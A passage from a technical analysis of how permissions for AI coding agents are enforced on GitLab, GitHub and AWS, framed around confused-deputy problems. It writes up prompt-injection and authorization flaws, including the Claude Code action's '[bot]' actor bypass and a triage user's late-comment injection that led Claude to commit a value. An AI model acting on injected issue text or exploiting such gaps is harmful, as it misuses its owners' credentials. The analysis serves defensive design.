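Other records attribute the agent's work differently. When the agent pushes a commit (a saved change to the code) directly, Git lists the service account as the author and Ana as the committer. GitLab lists Ana as the author of the agent's merge requests (proposed changes) so that she can't approve her own agent's work. It is also moving towards listing the human as the author of comments an agent writes. An auditor who searches only for the service account's name will therefore miss some of what the agent did.

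The evidence of what an agent read is weaker. GitLab tells investigators to treat a service account's project membership, sessions and data access as separate signals. Membership shows only that the account could read payroll. The data-access audit events record requests to GitLab's REST API but omit requests to its GraphQL API and Git operations such as cloning a repository. An agent could therefore copy a whole project without producing such an event. The job log would show the commands that ran, but an investigator would have to know to look there.

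### Runs with no human

The intersection rule needs a requester, and a job that starts automatically has none. Lampson and colleagues had the same problem with jobs that keep running after their owner logs out. They suggested a separate program, controlled by the user, that would keep renewing her delegation, but admitted, "We have not worked out the details".

GitLab at first refused runs that weren't linked to a human. A composite identity without that link could access nothing, and the company was considering links to other kinds of principal for autonomous work. GitLab's *Enable SAs to run system-triggered Duo flows without composite identity* ("SAs" are service accounts and "flows" are sequences of agent steps) took a simpler approach, giving each scheduled run a token that belongs to the service account, contains no user ID and expires after an hour. GitLab first checks that the account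 is active, is a member of the project and isn't shared across the installation. Under GitLab's *Adds flow schedule execution*, the system skips a failed run instead of retrying it, and turns the schedule off after three failures in a row.

For these runs, the effective permissions are P(a) within the fixed scope. According to GitLab's user documentation, the service account's role is the only limit on what a scheduled flow can do. The agent that answered Ben's salary question used this design. Anyone who can edit a scheduled run's instructions, or add text that the agent reads during the run, may be able to direct the agent's full authority.

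GitLab's ordinary scheduled jobs run with the permissions of the person who owns the schedule, according to a copy of its manual that Debian distributes. One user complained to GitLab that a schedule breaks when its owner's account is deactivated, and that a large organization struggles to find out which schedules a departing employee owns. GitLab's *Associate pipeline schedules with bot users* proposes letting a bot account run schedules instead.

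A company could also keep the intersection and use the schedule's owner as u. Runs would still stop when she left, but that may be right for an agent that nobody is answerable for any more. This would also be closer to the view of Ibrahim and Li, who require agents to function only with a user's delegation. If the runs have to outlast any one employee, they need an account with a smaller P(a). GitLab's first version reused the account that also served human requesters, but its current documentation describes a dedicated account for scheduled runs. In the worked example, the nightly account should be able to write to web-app and have no access to payroll.

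### When nothing is left

Ben's salary question needs one permission, so its task scope is {read payroll}. The intersection is then empty:

{open issues, write} ∩ {open issues, write, read payroll} ∩ {read payroll} = ∅

This is the correct security decision, but somebody still has to decide what the agent does next. GitLab's *Permissions model suggestion for DAP*, an October 2025 proposal for the Duo Agent Platform, lists this as an open question. It also raises the alternative of specifying which roles may run each agent. That would stop Ben before the task starts, but a role is a poor guide to which resources a task will need.

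The intersection can also be empty when the requester has every permission she needs. Some GitLab customers use a setting that prevents anyone from adding new members to their projects. GitLab's *Composite identity should work on projects where project members cannot be added* reports that the agent's service account can't join these projects. P(a) is therefore empty there. The person who reported the problem saw the agent's session open, do nothing, produce no logs and eventually fail without an explanation. The product looks broken to a user, and an administrator who wants it to work may be tempted to give the service account more access than it needs.

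GitLab proposes exempting these service accounts from the setting. It argues that the same people can still act on the project, because the account is only a constrained proxy for a person who already has access, unlike other bots, which act on their own. But the argument fails if the exempted account can also run on a schedule, as it could in GitLab's first version of scheduled runs. The account would then be a new actor in a project whose owners had decided to admit none. The exemption is defensible for an account that always needs a human, but it should not extend to the dedicated accounts for scheduled runs.

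### The token that lost the human

Composite identity works only if the human user's ID number reaches every component that makes an access decision. It did not reach GitLab's dependency proxy, which stores copies of the software images that automated jobs download. GitLab's *Dependency proxy does not support composite identities* reports that a bot account received "not found" errors for images that a regular user could download from the same group. The errors broke automated jobs that relied on such accounts.

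GitLab's *Fix composite identity support for dependency proxy access* identifies two faults. The proxy required membership in the group that owned the images, but GitLab adds agents' service accounts only to individual projects. The check on the service account therefore failed before GitLab could check the human.

The other fault was in the credentials. The proxy exchanges the agent's original token for a short-lived one, which the agent's job uses to download the image. This second token contained the service account's number but not the human's. The service account required a linked human, so GitLab refused the request when the proxy received a token without one.

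GitLab fixed this by copying the human's number into the second token and restoring the link when the proxy receives it.

The bug denied access to people who should have had it, which is the safer way to fail. If GitLab had checked only the service account when the human was missing, the same omission would have turned P(u) ∩ P(a) into P(a), and probably nobody would have complained. The Java vendors disagreed about the same choice, whether to deny or allow access, when a search reached the end of the stack.

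The repair for the membership fault loosened the intersection rule. A service account with a valid link to a human now passes its half of the proxy's group check, so the human's membership decides the outcome and the effective permission for these images is P(u). That is a small concession for downloading stored copies of software. If GitLab did the same for its projects, the agent could open any project its requester could, including those it had not been added to.

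## Repository roles: who may start an agent and who may approve its work

Composite identity checks two sets of permissions at every request. Many coding agents use a simpler system, in which software checks a person's repository role when the agent starts and another person approves the agent's work before it reaches the main branch. A company can set this up with the roles it already assigns, because code hosting platforms have long controlled who may start automated jobs and who may approve changes.

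GitHub Actions is GitHub's system for running automated jobs. A workflow is a file in the repository that lists jobs and the events that start them, such as someone opening an issue, adding a label or pushing a commit. The actor is the account that caused the event. A role becomes a gate when software stops the run if the actor's role is below a required minimum.

The usual minimum role for starting an agent is "write", which makes sense if the agent can access only that repository. Ben can already change any branch of web-app except main, so an agent that writes to a branch for him saves him time but gives him no new power. But the company's agent can also access payroll. Ben's role in web-app has no bearing on payroll, yet it would let him start the agent and get an answer to his salary question.

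Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's own coding agent, stays within that limit. According to GitHub's *Application card*, it responds only to users with write access, can access only the repository it is working in, and can push only to a single branch, which can't be the default one. It could once treat a colleague's comment on its proposed changes as an instruction even when the comment wasn't meant for it. Since August 2025, it has ignored such comments unless someone with write access mentions it by name, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025).

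### One run from start to finish

GitHub Agentic Workflows is a system for running agents from several vendors inside GitHub Actions. Suppose web-app has a workflow that tries to fix any issue with the label "fix", and Cy has reported a bug in a public issue. Based on GitHub's *Security Architecture*, a run goes like this:

1. Ana adds the label, and GitHub creates an event with her as the actor.
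2. Before the agent starts, a separate job looks up Ana's role in web-app. By default, only people with the write, maintain or admin role pass.
3. Another step cleans up the text of the issue, for instance by removing control characters and links to untrusted sites.
4. The agent reads the issue and the code. It has read-only permissions on GitHub, so it edits a temporary copy.
5. When the agent finishes, the system saves its edits as a patch (a file that lists the differences), along with a request to open a pull request, GitHub's name for a proposed change.
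6. A second AI agent, which also can't write, examines the patch for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds any, the run ends and nothing reaches the repository.
7. A job with write permission applies the patch to a new branch and opens the pull request as a draft.
8. Someone reviews the change, and Ana merges it.

GitHub calls the writes in step 7 "safe outputs". The workflow's author declares in advance which kinds of write the agent may request and how many. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the default is one pull request per run, with at most 100 files and 1,024 kilobytes of changes. Unless the author sets a different policy, the write job rejects patches that touch protected files, which include dependency lists, instruction files for agents, and the directory that holds the workflows. If the author specifies drafts, the agent can't turn a draft into a finished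 pull request. It also can't choose another target branch unless the author allows it.

The declared outputs are the task scope S in the formula for effective permissions, and a person sets them before the agent reads any of Cy's text. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the designers assumed an agent would try to read and write things it shouldn't, so they keep the credentials for writing, and even those for calling the language model, outside the agent's container. If Cy's issue misleads the agent, the agent has no write token to misuse.

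The write job does have a token, and it acts on requests from an agent that Cy can influence, so it is also a deputy, though one that is much harder to confuse. It can count files and recognize protected ones, but it can't determine whether removing a login check belongs in a bug fix. The agent in step 6 might detect the problem, but it is also a language model reading material that Cy influenced. By default it uses the same engine as the workflow, so the same text might mislead it.

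The role check is weaker than the intersection rule because it happens only once, at the start. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* now includes an experimental output that merges pull requests. Ben is not allowed to merge in web-app, but he can start a workflow that requests a merge. The role check would not stop that merge, so the company would depend on the branch's protection rule and the conditions set for that output.

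Some of the other protections are also defaults that a workflow's author can change. GitHub's settings reference, *Frontmatter*, shows that an author can give the agent itself write permissions, although the system's strict mode rejects them. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* describes a setting for changing which roles may start a run. It also says that the role check applies to pushes, issues and pull requests but not to schedules, which GitHub classes as safe. Schedules are safe in the sense that Cy can't trigger them, but the nightly run can still read the issue he posted that afternoon. So can the run that Ana starts, because the role check applies to whoever triggers the run and does not filter content by its author's role.

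### Writing code and running it

A workflow file sits in the repository with the rest of the code, and by default everyone with write access can trigger workflows. GitHub used to decide what to run using only the workflow file in the commit that triggered it. Anyone who could write code could therefore, in effect, also run it with the workflow's authority. This is how the agent in web-app could gain permissions missing from its row of the table.

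In June 2026, GitHub released a public preview of rules that separate permission to start an agent from permission to approve its work. Administrators write an allow list, which GitHub checks before any run starts. Actor rules specify who may trigger workflows, and they can name individual users, repository roles, GitHub Apps (software that acts on GitHub under its own account) and Copilot. Event rules specify which kinds of event may trigger them. According to GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*, administrators can set the rules for an enterprise, an organization or a single repository, and can first try them in a mode that reports what they would block without blocking it.

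For web-app, the company could let Ben and the agent write code but allow only Ana to trigger workflows. The table of permissions would then need another column, since "write" would no longer include triggering workflows. The drawback is that Ben would have to wait for Ana before finding out whether his tests pass.

Copilot has worked under a similar restriction for longer. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open source project. When Copilot pushes a change, the workflows don't run until a person with write access approves them. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn off this requirement for a repository, because waiting for a human slows down testing. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* advises reviewers to be especially alert to changes in the workflow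 directory before approving a run. If the company turned the approval off, code that Cy's text had influenced could run with the workflows' credentials before anyone had read it.

### The actor whose name ended in "[bot]"

A role gate also depends on identifying the actor correctly. Anthropic publishes an action (a reusable workflow component) that runs its coding agent, Claude Code, in a repository. The documentation stated that only users with write access could trigger the action, but *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) showed that the action's code enforced a looser rule.

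The function that checked for write access accepted any actor whose name ended in "[bot]", as the names of GitHub Apps do, without looking up its permissions. Anyone can register a GitHub App and use it to open an issue in any public repository, even one where nobody has installed the app. Cy would therefore have passed the check by using an app he had registered himself, although he would have failed it under his own name. RyotaK, a researcher at the security company GMO Flatt Security, suggests that trusting apps seems reasonable at first because a repository's administrators have normally chosen to install them.

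The action also checked that the actor was a human user, but only in the mode where people call Claude by mentioning it, not in the mode that automatically runs a prepared prompt. By default, the action used the token of Anthropic's own GitHub App, which could read and write the repository's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. An outsider's text could therefore reach an agent with all of those permissions. Anthropic's repository for the action ran a similar workflow, so an attacker could have changed code that many other projects use.

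Unlike Ana's bug fix, this case meets Siu and colleagues' condition for a confused deputy. The outsider started the run, so correctly checking the requester's role would have stopped it before the model read anything.

RyotaK reported the fault on January 12, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by adding the check for a human actor to the automatic mode. The check blocked apps by default, so the role lookup only had to handle people. Anthropic rated the vulnerabilities in RyotaK's report 7.8 out of 10 on CVSS 4.0, a standard severity scale, and paid $3,800 plus a $1,000 bonus. Version 1.0.94 of the action contains all the fixes. The Hacker News found no public sign that anyone had used this attack against a live target. GitHub's actor rules would probably have stopped the attack too, since an unknown app would not have been on the allow list, but GitHub released them five months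 after the fix.

Some maintainers had chosen to let people without write access start the agent, using a setting in the action. Anthropic called this risky in its documentation and recommended it only for workflows with very limited permissions, such as those that label issues. But Anthropic's own example workflow for sorting new issues let anyone start the agent, and many projects copied it. In February 2026, attackers exploited a similar setup at Cline, which makes an AI coding tool. They published an unauthorized version of its software, which stayed available for about eight hours.

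RyotaK also objects that the permission to label issues includes permission to edit other people's issues. Someone who gained that permission through the sorting agent could rewrite a trusted user's request after the user had passed the role check. Anthropic responded by making the action ignore issues and comments edited after the event that triggered the run.

### The cutoff that followed the wrong event

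A cutoff of this kind requires the exact time of the triggering event. *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* (Jha, August 2026) describes a fault in how the same action determined that time. Jha's employer, the security company CodeAnt AI, had examined version 1.0.185.

Suppose the company gives Cy the "triage" role so that he can help sort bug reports. He can now manage labels as well as comment, but he still can't write code or start Claude. At 10:01, Ana adds the label that starts a run. The action checks her role using the event GitHub sent for that label, and she passes. It then has to exclude any comments posted after 10:01. But to find the cutoff time, the action searched the issue's history for the latest event with the same label, no matter who had caused it, instead of using the time of Ana's event. If Cy applied that label at 10:03, the action used his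 event instead of Ana's and moved the cutoff to 10:03. A comment he had posted in between would then enter a run that Ana had authorized before he posted it.

The role check correctly rejected Cy whenever he tried to start a run, but he could still change what Ana's run read. Saltzer and Schroeder worried that a remembered check could become outdated when someone's authority changed, whereas here Ana's authority stayed the same and the input changed.

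Jha tested whether the fault could affect a repository without any hostile instructions. The maintainer told Claude to copy the latest approval value from the discussion into a file, and the late comment contained only such a value. Claude copied it, then committed and pushed the file. When the test required the label event to come from the same actor as the original, the action excluded the comment and Claude did not write the file. A model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would presumably have done the same in both cases, because Claude was following the maintainer's instructions.

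Exploiting the fault required a workflow that is triggered by a label and has write access, a collaborator with the triage role, good timing, and a task whose result the extra comment could change. Anthropic confirmed the fault on August 13, eight days after the report, rated it High (7.5 on CVSS 4.0), and paid a bounty. As of August 24, Jha had no confirmation of a fixed version.

Jha recommends carrying the identity of one event through the whole run, so that the event that passes the role check also sets the cutoff. If the action has to search the history, it should at least require the same actor and stop when several events match. Requiring the same actor isn't enough, since Ana might apply the label twice. Until there is a fix, a company can restrict who may apply the label. GitHub's actor rules don't help, because they check the event that starts a run, and Ana was allowed to start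 hers.

According to GitHub's *Triggers*, GitHub Agentic Workflows has an option to lock an issue from the start of a run until the agent finishes, to prevent changes in the meantime. The workflow's author has to turn it on.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties is the rule that nobody should approve their own work. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) recommends that repositories block people from approving their own pull requests, and rates not doing so as a medium-severity problem. Platforms usually enforce the rule by comparing the approver with the recorded author.

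Agents make the comparison between author and reviewer unreliable. If Ana directs an agent and the platform records the agent as the author, Ana looks like an independent reviewer. She could ask the agent for a change, approve it and merge it with no other human involved.

This is why GitLab lists Ana as the author of the agent's merge requests. By default, GitLab doesn't let authors approve their own merge requests, so the existing rule already covers the agent's work. An optional second rule stops anyone who committed code to a merge request from approving it. GitLab identifies these people by the committer's email address, so it has to list Ana as the committer too.

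When no human starts a run, it isn't obvious whom either rule should exclude. GitLab records the service account as both author and committer of the code from these runs, so the employee who wrote the schedule's instructions could presumably approve the result, even though she directed the agent as much as Ana did.

GitHub records Copilot as the author of its commits and the person who started the task as a co-author. The author rule wouldn't exclude Ana, so GitHub has a separate rule for Copilot's pull requests. If a repository requires approvals and Ana asks Copilot for a pull request, she can approve it, but her approval doesn't count towards the required number. The rule has become broader. In July 2025, GitHub described it only for people who had started the work by assigning an issue to Copilot. In the newest wording, GitHub tells readers, without that condition, that their approval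 of a Copilot pull request won't count and that another reviewer has to approve it.

GitHub's method records more accurately who wrote the code, but GitLab's is more robust because any rule based on a merge request's author will apply to the right person. GitHub's documented exception is specific to Copilot, so a company that runs its own agent through an ordinary GitHub App would need another way to stop Ana from approving work she requested.

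In web-app, the company can solve the problem by having Ben review the agent's fix before Ana merges it. He has write access, so GitHub counts his approval. This works better than relying on Ana alone to spot the missing login check, since she asked for the fix and may be inclined to trust it. But if Ben has directed some of the changes by mentioning Copilot in comments, he is not independent either, and someone else should review them.

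GitHub introduced unattended Copilot runs, called "automations", in June 2026 (*Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). These runs follow a different rule, under which GitHub attributes their code and pull requests to the automation's creator, who can't approve them (*About Copilot automations*). GitLab's scheduled runs lack this restriction. By default, automations also ignore events from people without write access, so an outsider's new issue doesn't start one.

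The automations themselves get less oversight. Anyone with write access can create one, and nobody else can see it, not even the repository's administrators. GitHub stores automations outside the repository, so colleagues don't review changes to an automation's instructions as they would changes to a workflow file. Other people can see the sessions an automation starts, including the prompt, but only after it has run. Automations work only in private and internal repositories, so Ben couldn't use one in web-app.

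### When software gives the approval

Separation of duties also fails if an author can use a program as the second reviewer. Even before coding agents, developers could write a workflow that approved their own pull requests, which satisfied the review requirement without anyone else reading the code. GitHub (2022) added a setting that stops such approvals from counting, but left them allowed by default to avoid breaking existing workflows. OpenSSF rates letting workflows approve pull requests as a high-severity problem.

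AI reviewers complicate the question of who may approve an agent's work, because they read the code. Since September 1, 2026, administrators have been able to let an approval from Copilot's code review count towards the required number of approvals. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), the feature is off by default, an enterprise or organization can forbid it, and a repository's administrators can restrict it to certain file paths. The approval lapses if someone pushes new commits, as a human reviewer's would.

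A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. GitHub's announcement of the approval feature doesn't exclude these pull requests. If Copilot's approval counts on them, Ben could ask Copilot for a change and have Copilot approve it. GitHub's rule would discount Ben's own approval, but he wouldn't need it in a repository that requires only one. The two Copilot products do different jobs, and the reviewer may well catch the cloud agent's mistakes. But text from Cy that misled one could also mislead the other, and neither is a second person who can answer for the decision.

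In web-app, Ana would still have to merge the change. In a repository where Ben can merge, there might be no other human involved. Agentic workflows can also remove people from the process, since their optional outputs include approving a pending workflow run and submitting a review that approves a pull request. GitHub recommends limiting reviews to comments by default. A company that wants faster approvals for documentation could let Copilot approve changes to those files and still require a human to approve changes to the login code.

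## Cloud IAM policies as limits on an agent's role

GitHub checks Ben's role once, when he starts an agent, whereas a cloud provider checks permissions at every request, which is closer to what Saltzer and Schroeder meant by complete mediation. Amazon Web Services (AWS) documents these checks in detail. They are thorough, but they apply to the role the agent is using and don't involve Ben.

### Roles, trust policies and temporary credentials

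Unlike a GitHub role, an AWS role is an identity with its own permissions that a person or program takes on, or "assumes", for a limited time. The role's trust policy lists who may assume it, and its identity policy lists what they may then do.

A program assumes a role by calling the AssumeRole operation. If the role's trust policy allows the call, AWS returns temporary credentials, and the program signs its requests with them until they expire. This period is a session, which AWS treats as the principal behind each request. For agents, AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes.

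According to AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, a user who assumes a role "temporarily gives up its original permissions" and receives the role's instead. If a trust policy lets Ben assume a role that can delete files, he can delete them even though his own permissions don't allow it. That is reasonable because an administrator decided to trust Ben with the role. But when an agent assumes the role, the trust policy only has to name the agent's software, not the person using it.

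### How AWS evaluates a request

Six kinds of policy can affect a request:

| Policy | Where an administrator or program attaches it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | the role | grants permissions |
| Resource policy | a resource, such as a storage bucket | grants permissions to the principals it names |
| Permissions boundary | the role | sets the most the role's own policies can grant |
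| Session policy | one session, when it starts | sets a maximum for that session |
| Service control policy (SCP) | an account or a group of accounts | sets a maximum for the principals in those accounts |
| Resource control policy (RCP) | an account or a group of accounts | sets a maximum for access to the resources in those accounts |

An explicit deny in any applicable policy overrides every grant. AWS looks for an explicit deny first, then checks the resource control policies, service control policies, resource policy, identity policy, permissions boundary and session policy, in that order (AWS, 2025). If no policy grants the action, AWS refuses it.

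Resource policies are the complicated part. As AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains, within one account the permissions from identity and resource policies add up, so a grant in either is enough. The other four kinds of policy only take permissions away. For a session under a role, and leaving out explicit denies, this gives

allowed = SCPs ∩ RCPs ∩ (grants to the session ∪ [(identity policy ∪ grants to the role) ∩ boundary ∩ session policy])

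where both kinds of "grants" come from the resource policy. A boundary or session policy that nobody has set drops out of the formula.

The formula fails when a bucket's policy grants access to a named session of the role, because the boundary and the session policy don't limit that grant. They do limit a grant to the role itself. An administrator who wants to open a bucket to one agent could easily name the session because that looks more precise, which would exempt the agent from both limits. A session's name is also weak evidence of what the session is for, since the program that calls AssumeRole chooses it. AWS documents a similar exemption for bucket policies that name everyone as the principal but use a condition to narrow access to one role. An explicit deny still works in both cases, so it is the safer way to write a limit that must always hold.

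### One delete request

Suppose the company stores finished versions of web-app in a bucket called web-app-builds on S3, AWS's storage service. Ben may list and read the files. The agent publishes new versions and clears out old ones, so its role has this identity policy:

Allow: list the bucket web-app-builds

Allow: read, write and delete files in web-app-builds

The agent now asks S3 to delete a file:

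| Check | What AWS finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit deny | none | continue |
| RCP | the default, which allows everything | continue |
| SCP | allows all S3 actions | continue |
| Resource policy | none on this bucket | continue |
| Identity policy | allows deleting files | continue |
| Permissions boundary | allows all actions on this bucket | continue |
| Session policy | none | allowed |

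The company could stop the deletion at several points. AWS gives an example with nearly the same role, in which the program that starts the session passes a session policy allowing only listing, reading and writing. The session then has only the permissions that both the role and the session policy grant, so the last check blocks the deletion. The example then adds a bucket policy that denies deletion to everyone, so the first check blocks it, whatever the role's policy grants.

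### The person missing from the checks

The table would be the same if Ben asked the agent to delete the file. Ben may only read the bucket, but the agent may delete from it, and AWS checks the agent's permissions. The request therefore meets Siu and colleagues' condition for a confused deputy, even though every policy works as AWS documents it. A bucket policy that explicitly denied Ben wouldn't stop the deletion, because the principal making the request is the role's session.

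The role's identity policy, its boundary and the organization's policies determine P(a) in the earlier formula, P(u) ∩ P(a) ∩ S. A session policy can supply the task scope S. IAM has nothing that supplies P(u) by default.

On Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's hosting platform for agents, each agent runs under an execution role. AWS explains that this role's permissions apply to everything the agent does, and that the platform's settings can't narrow them for a single run. The role may also be too broad from the start. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found this problem in the role that AWS's starter toolkit created automatically.

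AWS tells customers to assume that an agent could use any permission it has. It advises them to ask how much damage the agent could do outside its intended use, as well as what the agent needs. This is good advice for sizing P(a), but a role sized for everyone who uses the agent will still exceed what some of them are allowed to do. The company can't remove the delete permission, because the agent needs it to delete old versions for Ana.

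### Repair one: a session limited to the user's rights

The most direct fix is to turn Ben's permissions into a session policy. AWS accepts managed policies, which are reusable policies stored under their own names, as session policies. In one AWS example, an agent assumes a broad role but passes AWS's standard read-only policy, so the session can only read. If Ben's access comes from a managed policy, the company could pass that policy whenever Ben starts a task. The session would then have only the permissions shared by Ben's policy and the agent's role, so the company could apply the intersection rule using records it already keeps.

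The session policy would be an imperfect copy of Ben's rights because it wouldn't include a boundary on his account or a bucket policy that names him. Many people who use agents also have no IAM permissions that could be copied. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* points out that an application's users often log in through a separate identity provider and have no AWS identity.

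The repair also depends on which software calls AssumeRole. AWS suggests that the agent's code call it before each use of a tool, with a session policy for that tool. But if the agent can also run arbitrary commands, text from Cy might lead it to call AssumeRole again without the session policy. It would be safer for separate software to make the call and give the agent only the resulting credentials.

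AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a design that closes this gap. Sales and finance employees share one agent, which answers questions from a database table, and each department should see only its own records:

1. An employee logs in, and the company's identity provider issues a signed token that includes the employee's department.
2. The agent's code sends this token to AWS and asks for a session under a role that all the employees share.
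3. AWS checks the token's signature, its expiry time and whether the provider issued it for this application. It then attaches the department to the session as a tag.
4. The role's policy allows a session to read only those records whose key matches its tag.
5. AWS refuses any other read, whatever query the agent sends.

The agent's execution role can only request these sessions and has no access to the table itself, so the agent can't read the table by skipping the procedure. It also can't change the department without invalidating the signature. If an administrator forgets to let the role accept tags, AWS says it silently drops them and refuses the later reads, so the mistake blocks access instead of granting it.

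This works well for departments, but it limits a salesperson's session to what Sales can see, which may differ from what that salesperson can see. To apply the design to web-app-builds, someone would have to choose an attribute that separates Ben from Ana and write a policy that maps it to S3 permissions. Unless that attribute already controls what people can do, the company would have a second set of rules to maintain instead of reusing its existing ones.

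IAM can't enforce every limit of this kind. When the same agent searches a knowledge base (a searchable document collection on AWS), its own code adds the filter for the user's department. IAM has no condition that can inspect the filter, so a fault in that code could expose another department's documents. AWS suggests separate knowledge bases for departments that need stricter isolation.

Kenneth Hartman, an instructor at the security training company SANS, argues in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* that static IAM policies can't adapt to an agent's changing tasks without granting too much access. He proposes a broker that evaluates each request and issues credentials lasting seconds to minutes. In his example, an agent gets a token that can only read monitoring data and expires after 60 seconds, so an attacker who takes over the agent can't also reach its database or chat system.

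Hartman's objection holds for a role's identity policy, but session policies already let AWS customers vary permissions by task. The narrow scope in Hartman's example provides more protection than the short lifetime, which is useful mainly against stolen credentials. AWS says an agent can make thousands of requests in seconds, so a 60-second token with permission to delete would last long enough to empty Ana's bucket.

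### Repair two: passing the user's identity to the service

Many of a company's records are in services that don't use IAM. For these, AWS offers AgentCore Identity, which keeps a directory of agents and obtains credentials for them. The agent has a workload identity separate from its IAM role. When Ben starts a task, AgentCore Identity verifies his login token and issues a workload access token that identifies both him and the agent. The agent can exchange this for a token that a particular outside service accepts. AWS made this kind of exchange generally available in April 2026, so users no longer have to consent separately for each service (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange*, 2026).

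In AWS's example, the outside service is Salesforce, which stores a company's customer records. Salesforce finds the employee's account and returns a token for it. The agent's query doesn't filter by the employee's department, because Salesforce applies its existing sharing rules. The agent can't obtain a token for anyone else, because the workload access token ties each request to the person who logged in.

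If the company kept payroll in such a service, the service would look up Ben in its own records and refuse him. This reuses existing permissions more directly than anything else in the two repairs, since nobody would have to translate Ben's rights into another policy language. A change to his rights would take effect wherever the service checks its current records.

The drawback is that the receiving service may apply only the user's permissions. AWS's announcement describes the new token as scoped down and carrying the identities of both the user and the agent. But the Salesforce example requests no specific scopes and configures the exchange without a separate token for the agent. Salesforce then applies its sharing rules as it would to the employee, so the company has to set any narrower limit on the agent when it registers the application in Salesforce. Without such a limit, the agent's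 effective permissions in Salesforce are close to the user's own, P(u).

| | Session limited to the user | User's identity passed to the service |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the user's rights | AWS, using IAM policies | the receiving service, using its own records |
| What the company has to write | a session policy, or a policy based on tags | the connection between the two identity systems |
| Does the agent's role still limit the action? | yes | only if the service also restricts the agent |
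| Suitable for | S3 buckets, database tables | services with their own permissions for each user |

A company with both kinds of resource needs both fixes. For web-app-builds, the session is the better choice because S3 can evaluate it directly. Putting Ben's name in a token would have no effect if the agent still signed its S3 requests with an unrestricted role.

### Should the agent have its own identity?

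AWS recommends that agents have their own identities and never assume roles meant for people. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* explains that when an agent does assume such a role, the log doesn't distinguish the agent from the user, and the agent has all of the user's permissions until the session ends. The same objections apply to impersonation. The request should instead include the user's identity as signed information that a service can check.

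To enforce this, AWS suggests tagging agents' roles and the roles that people use, and writing an SCP that forbids any principal tagged as an agent from assuming a role tagged for people. The SCP also blocks agents from reaching those roles through role chaining, in which one role assumes another. It applies across the accounts where the company attaches it, so an overly broad trust policy in one of them doesn't override it.

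AWS takes nearly the opposite approach with its AWS MCP Server, which lets coding assistants call more than 15,000 AWS operations using the developer's own credentials. AWS says customers wanted agents to work with their existing permissions rather than having to build a separate permissions model for AI. AWS used to require special permissions to use the server, but it now says in its troubleshooting advice that these have no effect and that only the developer's permissions for the underlying service count.

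If Ben asks his coding assistant to delete from web-app-builds through the server, AWS refuses because the assistant has Ben's permissions and Ben may not delete. This also saves anyone from having to write a role for the agent or predict which of the 15,000 operations it will need. But when Ana uses the assistant, it can delete anything she can. AWS warns elsewhere that such broad permissions rely on human judgment.

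AWS's compromise is to mark requests that come through its MCP servers. The server adds a condition key (a piece of information about the request that policies can test) called aws:ViaAWSMCPService, which the caller can't forge. The company could then write:

Deny: delete files in any bucket, if the request came through an AWS MCP server

Ana can still delete files herself, but her assistant can't delete them through the server. If the company has turned on logging for this type of event, the log records both her session and the MCP server, which answers much of the objection about attribution.

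The agent's effective permissions are then P(u) minus whatever the company denies. A missing deny rule lets an agent with the developer's credentials do something nobody considered, whereas an agent with its own role starts with no permissions, so an omission in its policy makes a task fail. Deny rules are also easy to get slightly wrong. One of AWS's sample policies, meant to separate two MCP servers, denies requests whose server name doesn't equal a given value. A request that Ana makes directly has no server name, and IAM treats a missing value as "not equal", so the rule would block her too. The version in AWS's longer guide also checks that the request came through an MCP server.

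More seriously, the deny rule covers only one of the agent's routes to S3. Coding assistants can usually run commands on the developer's computer. If Ana's assistant runs a delete command there, the request goes straight to S3 with her credentials and without the condition key, and AWS allows it. AWS acknowledges this and advises companies to rely on the role's own permissions for such requests or to remove the agent's ability to run commands.

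If Ana runs an assistant on her own computer, letting it use her credentials is defensible when her role is narrow or the assistant can't run commands. Otherwise she should give it a separate role, as AWS also recommends, although she still chooses which credentials to configure on her own machine. If Ana and Ben share an agent, running it as the user would mean giving it each person's credentials in turn. A separate identity combined with one of the two repairs is better for a shared agent, because the agent's access stays limited even when Ana makes the request.

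### Condition keys against confused deputies

AWS dealt with confused deputies long before it hosted agents. Its document *The confused deputy problem* describes a company that hires an outside firm to monitor its cloud spending. The company creates a role that the firm may assume and tells the firm the role's name. Another customer of the firm learns or guesses that name and submits it as its own. The firm then assumes the role and reads the first company's data for the wrong customer, much as Hardy's compiler opened the billing file.

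The remedy is an external ID, a different one for each customer, which the firm includes whenever it assumes a role for that customer. The company's trust policy accepts only the ID the firm assigned to the company. The other customer can still submit the role's name but can't change which ID the firm sends, so AWS refuses the request.

The same fault can arise between AWS's own services. CloudTrail, the logging service, can write to a bucket in another account if the bucket's policy trusts CloudTrail. Without further conditions, a stranger who knows the bucket's name could configure CloudTrail to write logs there from the stranger's account. AWS services therefore attach information about whom they are working for, and a bucket's policy can test it:

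- aws:SourceArn identifies the specific resource, such as one particular log configuration.
- aws:SourceAccount identifies the account.
- aws:SourceOrgID identifies the organization that the account belongs to, and aws:SourceOrgPaths its place within that organization.

AWS recommends the first two for Amazon Bedrock, its service for AI models, as well.

These keys can stop a stranger's AWS account from using the company's resources through a shared service, but they can't distinguish Ben from Ana, because both use the same agent in the same account. The keys are also present only when an AWS service makes a request under its own identity, so a policy can't test them when the company's agent deletes a file under its role.

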